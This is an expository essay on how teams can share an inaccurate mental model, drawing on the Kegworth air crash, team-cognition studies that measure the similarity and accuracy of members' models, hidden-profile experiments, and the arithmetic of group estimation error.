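# Shared but inaccurate mental models: groupthink, withheld dissent and joint fixation in crises

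## What a shared mental model is, and how agreement and accuracy are measured

A mental model is a person's organised understanding of how a situation works, used to explain events and predict what comes next. When members of a team understand a situation in similar ways, psychologists say they have a shared mental model. The idea grew out of research on military crews and other teams that act under time pressure, and most of that research treats sharing as an advantage. But a team can also share an inaccurate model, and its members may then help one another carry out the wrong plan.

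This happened on 8 January 1989 aboard a British Midland Boeing 737 flying from London to Belfast. During the climb, a fan blade broke in the left engine, the airframe shuddered and the pilots smelled burning. The commander asked which engine was at fault. The first officer began to say "left", then said it was the right one, and the commander told him to throttle it back. As he did so, the shuddering stopped. Convinced that they had found the fault, the pilots shut down the healthy engine and diverted to East Midlands Airport, dividing the radio calls, checklists and flying between them. Three cabin attendants had seen fire at the left engine, but nobody told the pilots. The left engine lost power 2.4 nautical miles from the runway. The aircraft hit a motorway embankment near Kegworth, and 47 passengers died. *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire*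 (Trimble, 1990), the official investigation, blamed the misdiagnosis on both pilots reacting too quickly, before they had positive evidence of which engine was failing.

*Measuring Team Knowledge* (Cooke, Salas and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes the team mental model, which members bring from training and experience, from the team situation model, which they form while an event unfolds. Both were wrong in that cockpit. The commander seems to have distrusted engine vibration gauges because of his experience with older aircraft, and neither pilot noticed that the left engine's gauge stood at its maximum for about three minutes. Their situation model was that the right engine had failed and that they had dealt with it. The commander later explained that he had suspected the right engine because he thought it supplied most of the cabin's air. Trimble doubted that this reasoning had time to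 influence him and thought it more likely that he had provisionally accepted his colleague's word.

### Why similarity should help

Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas brought mental models into team research in 1990 to explain how expert teams coordinate with hardly any talk. Soldiers who walk into an ambush, for example, have no time to confer, so each must use what he already knows to predict what the others will do. Lim and Klein (2006) argue in *Team mental models and team performance* that if all of them organise that knowledge in the same way, their predictions will be right and their actions will fit together. The benefit should be greatest where a team has few other ways to coordinate. A later meta-analysis, *Conditioning team cognition* (2023), supports a version of this, finding that team cognition matters most where leadership, structure or technology offer few substitutes.

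*Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) quotes the field's standard definition of shared mental models as knowledge structures that let members "form accurate explanations and expectations for the task". By that definition, the two pilots at Kegworth had no shared mental model, because their explanation was false. Such cases are clearer if similarity and accuracy are treated as separate properties. Similarity is how closely the members' models match one another, while accuracy is how closely those models match reality, which in practice usually means an expert's model.

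The word "shared" is also ambiguous, because it can mean held in common, like a belief, or divided up, like a workload. Cooke and colleagues point out that teams share knowledge in both senses. A surgeon and a nurse need some knowledge in common, but the nurse does not need to know everything the surgeon knows. In what follows, "shared" means held in common.

Researchers usually distinguish taskwork models, which cover equipment, procedures and conditions, from teamwork models, which cover who is responsible for what, how members communicate and what each is good at. Which engine had failed was a taskwork question, while whether a cabin attendant who sees flames should call the flight deck is a teamwork question. A crew can be right about one and wrong about the other.

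### From ratings to a score

Lim and Klein, for example, measured mental models in 71 infantry teams in the Singapore army. Ten weeks after the teams formed, each soldier received 14 statements about the task, such as "Team members understand the battlefield situation" and "The team is highly effective". He rated how related the two statements in each of the 91 possible pairs were, from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (highly related). He then did the same for 14 statements about teamwork.

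A program called Pathfinder turns each soldier's ratings into a sparse network that represents the soldier's beliefs, with statements as points and the closest relations between them as links. It treats the ratings as distances, so a small number means a close relation, and it keeps a direct link between two points only if no indirect route is shorter. Suppose the distance from A to B is 1, from B to C is 3 and from A to C is 5. The route from A to C through B adds up to 4, so Pathfinder drops the direct link.

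The next step compares two networks:

similarity = X / (T − X)

X is the number of links the two networks share, and T is the number of links in the first plus the number in the second. Subtracting X avoids counting the shared links twice. The result runs from 0 (no shared links) to 1 (identical networks). Averaging it over every pair of members gives the team's similarity. To measure accuracy, the researcher uses the same formula to compare each member's network with an expert's, then averages the results. Scores in the field can be low. The Singapore teams averaged about 0.2 on both measures, so two typical teammates shared about a fifth of their combined links.

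Other researchers skip the network and correlate two members' raw ratings, often with a procedure called QAP. The coefficient is an ordinary Pearson correlation, and QAP changes only how its statistical significance is tested. Lim and Klein scored 74 pairs of soldiers with and without the network, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.88 on average, so the choice of method matters little.

An invented example shows how much the similarity of team members' mental models can differ from their accuracy. Four statements, numbered 1 to 4, allow six possible links, and the expert's network contains three of those links. In a united team, all three members hold the same network, while in a divided team each member holds a different one.

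| | Links held | Score against the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1–2, 2–4, 1–3 | |
| United team, every member | 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 | 1/5 |
| Divided team, Ann | 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 | 1/5 |
| Divided team, Ben | 1–4, 2–4, 3–4 | 1/5 |
| Divided team, Cas | 1–3, 1–4, 2–3 | 1/5 |

Any two members of the united team hold the same three links, so their similarity is 3/(3 + 3 − 3) = 1.0, which is perfect agreement. Each member shares only the link 1–2 with the expert, so the team's accuracy is 1/(3 + 3 − 1) = 0.2. Even this score overstates the team's knowledge, since three links picked at random from the six possible ones would include at least one of the expert's 19 times out of 20.

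The divided team has the same accuracy, 0.2, but its similarity is also only 0.2, because any two members have just one link in common. Each of the expert's three links is held by someone in the divided team. Nobody in the united team holds 2–4 or 1–3, so discussion among its members won't reveal those links. But in the divided team, each correct link has one holder and each wrong link has two, so a majority vote would pick all three wrong links. The team benefits from its members' differences only if the one member who holds a correct link speaks up and persuades the others.

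### The four combinations

When similarity and accuracy are both high, members coordinate well and on the right plan. When both are low, they get in one another's way, but their disagreement at least shows that the matter is unsettled. At Kegworth, similarity was high and accuracy was low. Lim and Klein expected such teams to have little conflict and to coordinate their work towards the wrong priorities. Cooke and colleagues give the extreme example of a pilot and a navigator who choose the same wrong answer to every question in a test, and so score 100% for similarity and 0% for accuracy.

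The remaining combination, low similarity with high accuracy, is hard to achieve when everyone needs the same knowledge, because two people who both match the expert closely must also match each other. With the network score, their similarity can never be lower than the sum of their two accuracy scores minus 1, so two members who each score 0.9 against the expert must score at least 0.8 against each other. But members can agree perfectly at any level of accuracy, including zero. People are tempted to treat agreement as a sign of truth because accurate teams agree, even though many inaccurate teams do too.

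A team whose members have different jobs can have low similarity and high accuracy. For such teams, Cooke and colleagues propose scoring each member against the knowledge their role requires and checking coverage, the proportion of the necessary knowledge that at least one member holds. A flight crew in which everyone knows how to take off but nobody knows how to land would have high similarity but incomplete coverage.

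Three terms describe ways a team can agree, or seem to agree, on a wrong picture of a situation. Groupthink is the psychologist Irving Janis's term for a cohesive group's striving for agreement overriding its realistic appraisal of alternatives. Withheld dissent is disagreement that a member does not state to the group. Fixation is the failure to revise a diagnosis or plan as evidence against it accumulates, and it is joint fixation when the whole team shares it and no member corrects the others. Groupthink is a claim about motive and applies only to groups that value their own unity. Members can withhold dissent even in a group with no unity, for instance because a junior member is afraid of a senior one. Fixation can occur without a group or any pressure to agree, as when a pilot is flying alone. Members' private ratings would help to tell some of these cases apart. A team that is hiding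 dissent sounds unanimous in the meeting, but its members' private ratings are less similar, whereas the private ratings of a jointly fixated team are also highly similar.

### What the scores leave out

Most of this research measures agreement. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, who pooled 23 studies, note that the usual team-level figure reflects how similar the members' models are, regardless of their content. Different ways of measuring agreement also give different results. In *Evaluating shared mental model measures*, 96 pairs of students played a flight-combat game and judged the same eight concepts in three ways: how related they were, what order they came in, and which influenced which. If all three methods measured the same thing, pairs that agreed closely by one method should have agreed closely by the others, but the strongest correlation between any two methods had a magnitude of only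 0.26. The formula used to calculate agreement affected the results much less than the kind of judgment students were asked to make.

Resick, Murase and colleagues, in *Mental Model Metrics and Team Adaptability*, found a similar lack of correspondence among 56 four-person student teams running a simulated city. The methods also differed in how well they separated agreement from accuracy. Similarity and accuracy scores correlated at above 0.6 when members ranked decisions by priority or rated their importance, but at 0.37 with the network method. Network scores are therefore better evidence on teams that agree but are wrong, and findings from simple rating scales deserve more caution.

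Even network scores capture only knowledge that changes slowly. People need a quiet setting to fill in 91 ratings, and Cooke and colleagues judge such methods poorly suited to a situation model that changes from minute to minute. Adding up what individuals know can also overstate what the team knows. In one of their examples, a pilot knows of one threat on the route and the co-pilot knows of another further on. If the co-pilot stays silent out of deference, the crew will fly on as though the second threat did not exist.

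### When no expert model exists

The weakest point of the accuracy score is that it depends on experts. Lim and Klein averaged the networks of three army captains, each with at least five years' service. On familiar infantry work, the captains' agreement with one another was 0.71 for the task and 0.59 for teamwork, well short of 1. A separate panel of five experts supplied the material for the statements that the soldiers rated. Experts therefore shaped both the questions and the answer key, so a consideration that none of them thought of could not have appeared in anyone's network.

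For the simulated city, three members of the research team who knew the game well agreed on a single expert model. Resick and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study, because using a single model doesn't allow for several different models being accurate. In *Scaling the quality of teammates' mental models*, Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2005) compared teams' models with those of several experts who differed. They measured "quality" instead of "accuracy" because they held that more than one good model can lead to a good result. Using several experts is an improvement where good experts exist and their models differ.

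Comparing a team's model with an expert's does not help in a crisis without precedent. The students' city suffered an earthquake, but the researchers could study the game and work out which repairs would stop the population from leaving. Nobody has seen how a new kind of real crisis ends, and the people with the best claim to be experts may have learned from the same past cases as the team. A high accuracy score would then show only that the team agrees with the experts, which is another measure of similarity. Investigators can often build a proper standard afterwards, as Trimble did from the flight data recorder, but by then the team has already acted.

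## What team studies find when members agree on a wrong picture

Where experts do exist, researchers can score a team's mental models for both similarity and accuracy, then compare those scores with the team's performance. The united and divided teams in the invented example were equally wrong. If agreeing on a wrong picture does more harm than being wrong alone, teams like the united one should perform worse than teams like the divided one.

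To test this, researchers fit an equation to the scores of many teams:

outcome = b₀ + b₁S + b₂A + b₃(S × A)

S and A are a team's similarity and accuracy relative to the average team, so zero means average. The last term, called the interaction, lets the effect of similarity depend on accuracy, so one extra point of similarity changes the outcome by b₁ + b₃A.

If b₃ is positive, agreement helps accurate teams more than inaccurate ones, but it could still help every team. Inaccurate teams do worse when they agree than when they disagree only if the effect of agreement, b₁ + b₃A, is negative when accuracy (A) is low. A study can find a significant interaction without showing this.

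### A business game

The most direct evidence comes from *When shared cognition leads to closed minds* (Santos, Passos and Uitdewilligen, 2016), which followed 68 teams (319 people) through a five-week management competition. Teams were made up of employees, university students or both. Each ran a simulated company and competed with up to seven others for the highest share price. Once a week, the team made decisions about marketing, production, staff, purchasing and finance, then received a report on the results.

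In the third week, members rated how closely related four statements about timing were, two at a time, for a total of six pairs. The statements included "Allocate the time available for each activity" and "Establishment of a plan of week activities". Santos and colleagues measured similarity by correlating members' ratings, and accuracy by how far those ratings were from the average ratings of 12 people who had won earlier editions. A week later, members answered 15 questions about team learning, which covered whether they discussed errors, explored different views and drew conclusions together.

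Neither similarity nor accuracy predicted learning by itself, but their interaction did (b₃ = 2.15). Adding the interaction to the equation raised the explained variation in learning from 10% to 24%. In teams one standard deviation below average in accuracy, each extra point of similarity was associated with 1.15 points less learning on a seven-point scale. In teams one standard deviation above average, each extra point was associated with 0.45 points more learning, which was not significantly different from zero.

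A whole point of similarity is a large step, since the standard deviation was only 0.40. Putting more typical values into the equation gives the following differences in learning from an average team, where "low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above average:

| | Low similarity | High similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Low accuracy | +0.26 | −0.65 |
| High accuracy | +0.02 | +0.37 |

Among inaccurate teams, those that agreed scored about 0.9 points lower than those that disagreed. This gap is large, given that the standard deviation across all teams was 0.68. It also fits the stronger claim, because the effect of similarity is negative when accuracy is low.

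Santos and colleagues argue that learning dropped in teams that agreed on a wrong picture because members took each other's agreement as confirmation and saw nothing to discuss. Such a team becomes closed-minded, which Janis counted as a symptom of groupthink. Members with different ideas of how the week should go have a reason to talk, and may find the mistake by talking. Learning did not drop in the accurate teams that agreed, which suggests that the drop didn't happen simply because people who agree have less to talk about.

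The result relies on members' reports of their own team's learning, and nobody observed whether they discussed their errors. Learning also had no clear connection with success in the game. Santos and colleagues give its correlation with final share price as −.14 in their text and .14 in their table, and neither figure is significant. They argue for an indirect link, because learning correlated with members' ratings of how well the team adapted (r = .67) and those ratings correlated with share price (r = .31). But the same members rated both learning and adaptation, which tends to inflate the first correlation. The researchers also did not test whether the interaction predicted share price, so they did not show that agreeing on a wrong picture lowered it.

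The mental models also covered only timing, so a team could have a sound idea of its schedule and be badly wrong about its market. "Low accuracy" probably did not mean a seriously wrong picture, since a typical member's ratings seem to have been about one point away from the winners' on the seven-point scale. Santos and colleagues also concede that the winners might have won despite weak ideas about timing, so the winners' ratings are an uncertain standard for accuracy.

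### Infantry teams on an assessment course

Lim and Klein had a better measure of performance for their 71 Singapore army teams. Three weeks after the soldiers rated the statements, each team spent a day on a jungle course with six tasks, including laying an ambush, securing a road junction and carrying injured comrades to a helicopter landing point. Trained assessors scored the efficiency and quality of the team's work on each task.

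Lim and Klein found that the similarity and accuracy of team members' mental models each predicted performance. Together, the two measures explained 19% of the variation in performance beyond the differences between battalions for taskwork models, and 10% for teamwork models. Lim and Klein had expected similarity to matter more in teams with more accurate models, but the interaction between similarity and accuracy added nothing measurable for either type of model.

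There can be a real effect even when a result isn't significant, so the estimates are also worth examining. In teams of average accuracy, a one-standard-deviation increase in taskwork similarity was associated with a score about 0.33 points higher on the seven-point performance scale. In teams one standard deviation below average in accuracy, the increase was about 0.30 points. Both figures are very uncertain, but the best estimate is that agreement helped the less accurate teams almost as much as it helped teams of average accuracy.

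The narrow range of accuracy scores may be part of the explanation. One standard deviation below average was 0.16 and one above was 0.24, both far below the expert captains' agreement with one another, so Lim and Klein were comparing teams that all matched the experts poorly.

The tasks may also have protected the soldiers from the worst effects of a wrong picture. The army told each team what to do, so no team could secure the wrong junction the way the Kegworth pilots shut down the wrong engine. The top efficiency mark went to a team that "gets things done in the shortest time possible", a standard that rewards coordination. In the business game, by contrast, teams had to choose a strategy and revise it over several weeks. Both results could be right if agreement on a flawed model speeds up a team's immediate work but delays its discovery of the flaw, although neither study measured both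 effects.

### Simulated flights, cities and operating theatres

Mathieu and colleagues tested the idea with 70 undergraduate teams on a flight simulator. Sharing a teamwork model did not predict performance linearly, but its interaction with the model's quality did. Teams worked together and performed better when they shared a high-quality teamwork model than when they shared less or had a poorer one. This supports the milder claim that agreement helps more when the model is good. It does not show whether a team that shares a poor model does worse than one whose members hold different poor models, because the comparison groups both with the teams that did worse. The interaction also concerned models of teamwork, while a crisis team's most dangerous mistakes may be about the task.

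Results from the simulated city suggest the opposite. Resick and colleagues timed how long each of their 56 teams took after the earthquake to start on three urgent jobs: building power plants, clearing damaged land and building hospitals. When they measured mental models with the network method, similarity and accuracy interacted. Greater accuracy went with a faster response in teams whose members' models differed, but was almost unrelated to response time in teams whose models were alike.

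The same coefficients also show that more similarity went with a faster response in teams with below-average accuracy and a slower response in teams with above-average accuracy. This is the reverse of what Santos and colleagues found. In the business game, one standard deviation more similarity lowered an inaccurate team's learning by roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation, while in the city it improved an inaccurate team's speed by about the same amount.

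There are also reasons to doubt the city result. Resick and colleagues tested the interaction with three measures of mental models and two outcomes, and only one of the six tests was significant. The interaction did not predict the city's final population, which the teams were trying to increase. The students also filled in the questionnaires after two of the three rounds that followed the earthquake. A team that had recovered quickly may have formed its mental model by watching what worked, in which case the model resulted from the fast response.

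A smaller study used a more realistic medical task. For *Interactions of Team Mental Models and Monitoring Behaviors Predict Team Performance*, Burtscher, Kolbe and colleagues (2011) filmed 31 pairs, each an anaesthesia resident and a nurse, as they put a simulated patient under general anaesthetic. Two expert anaesthetists scored the pairs with a checklist. The similarity and accuracy of the pairs' mental models interacted to predict performance, but the interaction could have taken either the form seen in the business game or the form seen in the city, and its form is hard to estimate from only 31 pairs.

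Burtscher and colleagues also found that among pairs with dissimilar mental models, those who monitored each other more performed worse. Monitoring a teammate probably helps less when the two disagree about what that teammate should be doing. This complicates any advice to keep a team's views diverse, at least while its members are treating a patient together.

| Study | Teams | Outcome | Interaction of similarity and accuracy |
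|---|---|---|---|
| Santos and colleagues | 68, business game | Self-reported learning | Significant; in inaccurate teams, agreement went with less learning |
| Lim and Klein | 71, infantry | Assessors' ratings | Not significant for taskwork or teamwork |
| Mathieu and colleagues | 70, flight simulator | Teamwork and performance | Significant for teamwork models; best results when the model was shared and good |
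| Resick and colleagues | 56, simulated city | Speed of response; final population | Significant in one test of six; in inaccurate teams, agreement went with a faster response |
| Burtscher and colleagues | 31, simulated anaesthesia | Experts' checklist | Significant |

### Why the harmful combination is hard to catch

Similarity and accuracy tend to rise together. In the Singapore teams, their correlation was .57 for taskwork and .53 for teamwork. This is partly because members whose models are all accurate will also have similar models, but similarity and accuracy can also have a common cause. *Team Composition, Cognition, and Effectiveness* (2010), a study of 67 three-person teams in a simulated search-and-capture task, found that teams with higher average cognitive ability had models that were both more accurate and more similar. Teams with more agreeable members also had more similar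 models. Agreement that comes from agreeableness is a weaker sign of accuracy, since people can get along well and still be wrong.

Because similarity and accuracy are correlated, few teams have models that are very similar but inaccurate. If both scores follow a normal distribution and correlate at .55, fewer than three teams in 1,000 will be at least one standard deviation above average in similarity and at least one below average in accuracy. A sample of 71 teams will most likely contain none. About 11 of the 71 will be above average in similarity and below average in accuracy by any amount, but most of them will be close to average, where any harm would be small. The equation still gives an estimate for the extreme teams by extending a straight-line pattern from all the others.

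Santos and colleagues had less of this problem, as their similarity and accuracy scores correlated at only .15. This may be partly because they measured similarity by correlating members' ratings, which ignores how high the ratings are, while their accuracy score depends on it. If a team's members all rated every pair two points lower than the winners did but put the pairs in the same order, the team would count as similar and inaccurate, although its members understood which activities go together just as well as the winners. Some of the wrong agreement in the business game may have been harmless in this way, which would make the fall in learning harder to explain. Random error may also have lowered the correlation between the two scores, because a similarity score based on correlating six ratings is unreliable, and error in either score pulls the correlation towards zero.

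Sample size is a further difficulty. Lim and Klein suggest that they may have found no interaction because interactions are notoriously hard to detect, and they acknowledge that 71 teams gave them limited statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose that the equation explains 20% of the variation in performance and the interaction accounts for two of those percentage points. By a rough calculation, a study of 71 teams would detect the interaction about one time in four. An 80% chance would require more than 300 teams, which for a study like the one in Singapore would mean over 2,000 soldiers.

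Measurement error adds to the problem because the interaction multiplies two imperfect scores. If 70% of the variation in each score is real and the two scores are unrelated, only 49% of the variation in their product is real.

Small samples also exaggerate the effects that do reach significance. In the business game, an interaction had to add about five percentage points to the explained variation to be significant, so any significant interaction would look substantial, whatever its true size. Santos and colleagues found one that added 14 points. A repeat of their study would probably find a smaller effect, even if their explanation is right.

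### What pooling the studies can settle

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus used meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies and is the usual remedy for small samples. From 19 results covering 1,363 teams, they estimated that the similarity of members' mental models correlates with team performance at .33, after correcting for unreliable measurement. *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000) reports an early experiment of the kind they reviewed, in which Mathieu's group had 56 pairs of students fly missions in a combat simulation. Pairs with more similar models worked together better and, through that, performed better. The researchers knew they had left out the quality of the models, and wrote that "Similarity does not equal quality" in a passage that Lim and Klein quote.

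DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus did not analyse accuracy, and they excluded studies that compared members only with an expert and not with one another. A larger review by Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017), *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, covered 128 studies and 4,943 teams. It included accuracy, but in the same category as similarity. That category correlated with performance at .39 (95% confidence interval .34 to .44). Team cognition explained another 5% of the variation in performance after the researchers allowed for how united a team was and how well its members worked together. Combining similarity and accuracy is reasonable for testing whether team cognition matters at all, but the combined result can't show how teams perform when they have one without the other.

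In the kinds of teams psychologists have studied, members who see their work in the same way usually do better. This is evidence against the view that agreement is generally dangerous. But the finding is an average, so agreement could still harm a minority of teams. If it helped 60 of 71 teams and hurt the other 11, similarity and performance could still be positively correlated across the sample.

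Training had also given most members of these teams a roughly workable picture. The soldiers had ten weeks of instruction, and the students had just learned the rules of a game. In a crisis that nobody has trained for, many more teams may agree on a wrong picture, and the average from ordinary conditions would then be a poor guide.

### Accuracy on its own

The evidence that accuracy helps at any level of agreement is stronger than the evidence on the interaction between accuracy and agreement. In the Singapore study, the accuracy of taskwork models correlated with performance at .42, the highest of the four scores, compared with .29 for the similarity of those models. In the simulated city, teams with more accurate networks ended with larger populations, and similarity made no difference once accuracy was controlled for. Lim and Klein also cite *Performance implications of leader briefings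 and team-interaction training for team adaptation* (Marks, Zaccaro and Mathieu, 2000), which found that accuracy predicted performance among 79 three-member teams in a tank simulation.

Other results linking accuracy to performance are weaker. When Lim and Klein controlled for similarity and battalion in Singapore, accuracy was significant only because they used a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in the predicted direction alone. They report that in 2000 Webber and colleagues found no significant link between accuracy and performance, and that Mathieu and colleagues found none for the quality of a model taken by itself. In the business game, accuracy was unrelated to share price (r = −.05). Some of these weak or null results may be due more to the experts' answer key than to the teams.

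The tank experiment also suggests how to get better evidence on wrong agreement, because Marks and colleagues changed members' mental models by varying leaders' briefings and teams' training. They also varied whether the conditions were familiar, and found that mental models predicted performance more strongly in novel conditions than in routine ones. A wrong model may therefore matter most when a team faces something new.

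An experimenter could use briefings to create the teams that rarely occur naturally. Every member of one team would receive the same wrong briefing, while members of another would receive different briefings, each equally far from the truth. Both teams would then meet evidence that contradicted their briefings, and observers would record how long each took to change course. Santos and colleagues, Lim and Klein, and Resick and colleagues measured similarity but did not manipulate it, so they could not separate its effects from those of whatever had made the members agree. The direct evidence that wrong agreement is worse than wrong disagreement currently comes mainly from one study of self-reported learning, and the results from the simulated city are some evidence against that claim.

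## Why agreement can carry little information

The team studies leave open whether agreeing on a wrong picture does more harm than disagreeing about one. It is clearer how much a team's agreement should raise confidence in its conclusion. That depends on how the members came to agree, and the increase should often be slight.

### The arithmetic of a group's error

Suppose that several people estimate the same number and adopt their average, m, as the group's answer. If the true value is θ, the error in any one member's estimate, x, has two parts:

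x − θ = (x − m) + (m − θ)

The member's distance from the group's average is x − m, and the average's distance from the truth is m − θ. Squaring both sides gives:

(x − θ)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − θ) + (m − θ)²

Now average this over all the members. The middle term disappears, because the members' distances above and below their own average cancel out. The average of (x − m)² is the variance of the estimates, which measures how much the members disagree. Rearranging what is left gives:

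group's squared error = members' average squared error − variance

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, call this the diversity prediction theorem, a name they take from Scott Page. It is true of any set of numbers, whether or not the members are independent or unbiased. Here are two groups estimating a quantity whose true value is 10:

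| Estimates | Average | Members' average squared error | Variance | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 9, 14 | 9 | 17.7 | 16.7 | 1 |
| 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The members of the united group are slightly more accurate on average, yet their group's squared error is 16 times that of the divided group. One person in the divided group guesses far too low and another too high, so their errors largely cancel. When everyone gives the same estimate, no errors cancel, and the group's error is the same as each member's.

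Disagreement helps a group when its members err in opposite directions, but it does not automatically improve the group's answer. If the united group's estimates spread out to 2, 6 and 10, the variance rises from 0 to 10.7, but the members' average squared error rises by the same amount and the group's squared error stays at 16. A group can calculate its variance at any time, but it can't calculate either error until it learns the true value. Members can therefore infer from low variance only that the group's estimate is about as accurate as their individual estimates.

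The identity also assumes that the group can average its answers. The pilots at Kegworth had to shut down either the left engine or the right, and those options can't be averaged. Groups usually make such choices by voting, and the reliability of the vote depends on whether the voters tend to make the same mistake on the same occasion.

### How many independent judges a group is worth

Suppose two explanations of an emergency are equally likely and each of three advisers picks the right one 80% of the time. If the advisers work separately and all choose the same explanation, the odds that they are right are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. If two of them repeat what the first one said, the odds are only 4 to 1, even though anyone at the meeting would hear the same agreement.

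Most real groups fall somewhere between these extremes, and a formula shows where. Suppose that each of n judges makes errors with the same variance, σ², and that any two judges' errors correlate at r. The error of their average then has a variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For k judges with unrelated errors, it would be σ²/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the effective number of independent judges:

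n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Twenty judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 count as about 1.9 independent judges. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, or 2 here. If the correlation were 0.1, the same 20 judges would count as 6.9. Reducing what the judges have in common can therefore help more than adding judges. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) gives a related result from Robin Hogarth's work in the 1970s: for judges of a given reliability, combining their estimates helps less as those estimates become more correlated.

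Even this formula can overstate how much information the judges provide, because it covers only errors that vary from one question to the next. If every judge has the same bias on every question, averaging removes none of it, however many judges there are.

People are more likely to make the same errors when they have the same training, read the same briefing, watch the same instrument or copy one another. If the commander at Kegworth took the first officer's word, the two pilots' agreement was about as informative as one pilot's opinion.

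### Facts that only one member knows

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) showed how a meeting can fail to bring out what each member knows, even when members are free to talk and have no reason to hide anything.

They asked groups of four students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight favourable attributes and four unfavourable ones, while B and C each had four of both. The rest were neutral. In some groups, every member read everything. In others, each member read only part of the material, though the group as a whole had all of it. Each of these members saw all four of A's unfavourable attributes but only two of its eight favourable ones, with a different two for each member. In one version they also saw all of B's favourable attributes and only one of its unfavourable ones, so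 B looked best to most of them. This arrangement, in which members can identify the best answer only by pooling facts that each of them holds alone, is now called a hidden profile.

Of the 18 groups whose members had read everything, 83% chose A, compared with only 18% of the 38 groups with divided information. Stasser and Titus had warned all the students that their teammates might have facts they lacked. In the version that favoured B, discussion made things worse, raising the share of members who preferred B from 61% to 75%.

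Part of the explanation is simple sampling. If each person who knows a fact has a probability p of mentioning it, and people act independently, a fact known to n people comes up with this probability:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.3, a fact known to all four members comes up 76% of the time, while one known to a single member comes up 30% of the time. Applying these figures to the version that favoured B shows what an average discussion would contain:

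| Attributes | In the full profiles | Expected to come up |
|---|---|---|
| In A's favour | 8 | 2.4 |
| Against A | 4 | 3.0 |
| In B's favour | 4 | 3.0 |
| Against B | 4 | 1.2 |

A is clearly better on the full evidence, but B looks better in the discussion. The chance that all eight points in A's favour would come up is about 1 in 15,000. The calculation assumes that no one is biased or afraid to speak; a member who knows a fact and chooses to stay silent is a separate problem.

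Stasser and Titus argue that real groups also did worse because people recall and mention facts that support the candidate they already prefer. When students in the groups with divided information wrote down what they remembered, they recalled more of the winner's good points after the discussion than before it, even though most of them had read those points at the start. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008) also list biased recall as a cause of failure, along with having more information than anyone can remember.

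The experiment also tested whether disagreement would help groups find the right answer, A. In one version, two members of each group had material that favoured B and the other two had material that favoured C. Stasser and Titus expected the conflict to help by making members search harder, but 12% of these groups chose A, compared with 24% when everyone's material favoured B, a difference that was not significant. All seven groups that found A despite divided information happened to start with at least two members who preferred it.

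Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) confirmed the main result by combining 65 hidden-profile studies from a 25-year period. Groups mentioned far more of the information that everyone had than of the information that only one member had, and groups facing a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups with full information. Groups did better when they mentioned a larger share of the facts that only one member had. This mattered more than the share of the discussion they spent on those facts, so a team can discuss what everyone already knows as long as it also brings out what individual members know.

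These experiments exaggerate the danger in one way, because the researchers arranged the facts so that those everyone knew pointed to the wrong choice. In an ordinary meeting, the facts everyone knows will often point the right way, and Lightle and colleagues note that failing to share everything does not always hurt a group's performance. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* also suggests that groups may overlook fewer unshared facts when they believe their problem has a demonstrably correct answer. A crew looking for a fault can believe this more easily than a committee forecasting a kind of crisis that has never happened.

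A hidden profile makes a vote less informative, as the formula for independent judges implies. If four students prefer B because they all read the same four good things about it, their agreement adds little to any one student's opinion.

### When people see one another's estimates

In a hidden profile, members start out with the same evidence. People can also start with different views that converge as they learn what others think. To study this with as little social pressure as possible, Lorenz and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12, each student in a separate cubicle. The students answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006, and gave five estimates for each. Between rounds, they saw the group's average estimate on some questions, everyone's estimates on others, and nothing on the rest. Lorenz and colleagues paid them for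 accuracy and gave them no reason to conform.

When students saw others' estimates, the variance in their group fell sharply, but the error of the group's combined estimate hardly changed. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, and sometimes outside it. Yet the students became more confident than they did when they couldn't see others' estimates. A government consulting such a group would find a narrow range of confident answers and might reasonably, but wrongly, take this as a sign of accuracy.

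Lorenz and colleagues say that influence "undermines" the wisdom of crowds, but their own identity supports a more favourable reading. If variance falls while the group's squared error stays the same, the members' average squared error must fall by as much as the variance. Becker makes this point and reports that Farrell confirmed it in 2011 by reanalysing the Zurich data. In the example with a true value of 10, suppose that the members who guessed 4, 9 and 14 all move to 9. The group's squared error is still 1, and the members' average squared error drops from 17.7 to 1. However, the estimates no longer show the group's uncertainty, since they used to range from 4 to 14, which included the true value, and now they are all 9.

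Influence can even improve the group's answer. Becker describes an online experiment with 1,360 people, some of them in networks of 40, who estimated such things as the number of sweets in a jar. In networks where everyone had equally many connections, two rounds of seeing neighbours' average estimates cut the spread of opinion by 43% and the error of the group's average by 10%. People whose first guesses were good changed them less, so the others' estimates gradually moved towards theirs. In networks where one person had far more connections than the rest, the group improved if that person's estimate pulled it towards the truth and got worse if the estimate pulled it away. Becker's later experiment on financial forecasting did not reproduce the improvement in the group's average, so the benefit may depend on the task.

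According to *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, 2020), free discussion tends to resemble a network with one central person, because talkative or persuasive members gain extra influence. Whether this helps depends on how many members start on the same side of the group's average as the truth. Suppose the truth is 10 and five people guess 4, 5, 6, 7 and 18. Their average is 8, and only the person who guessed 18 is above it, as the truth is. If the most influential member is equally likely to be any of the five, discussion will pull the average away from the truth four times out of five.

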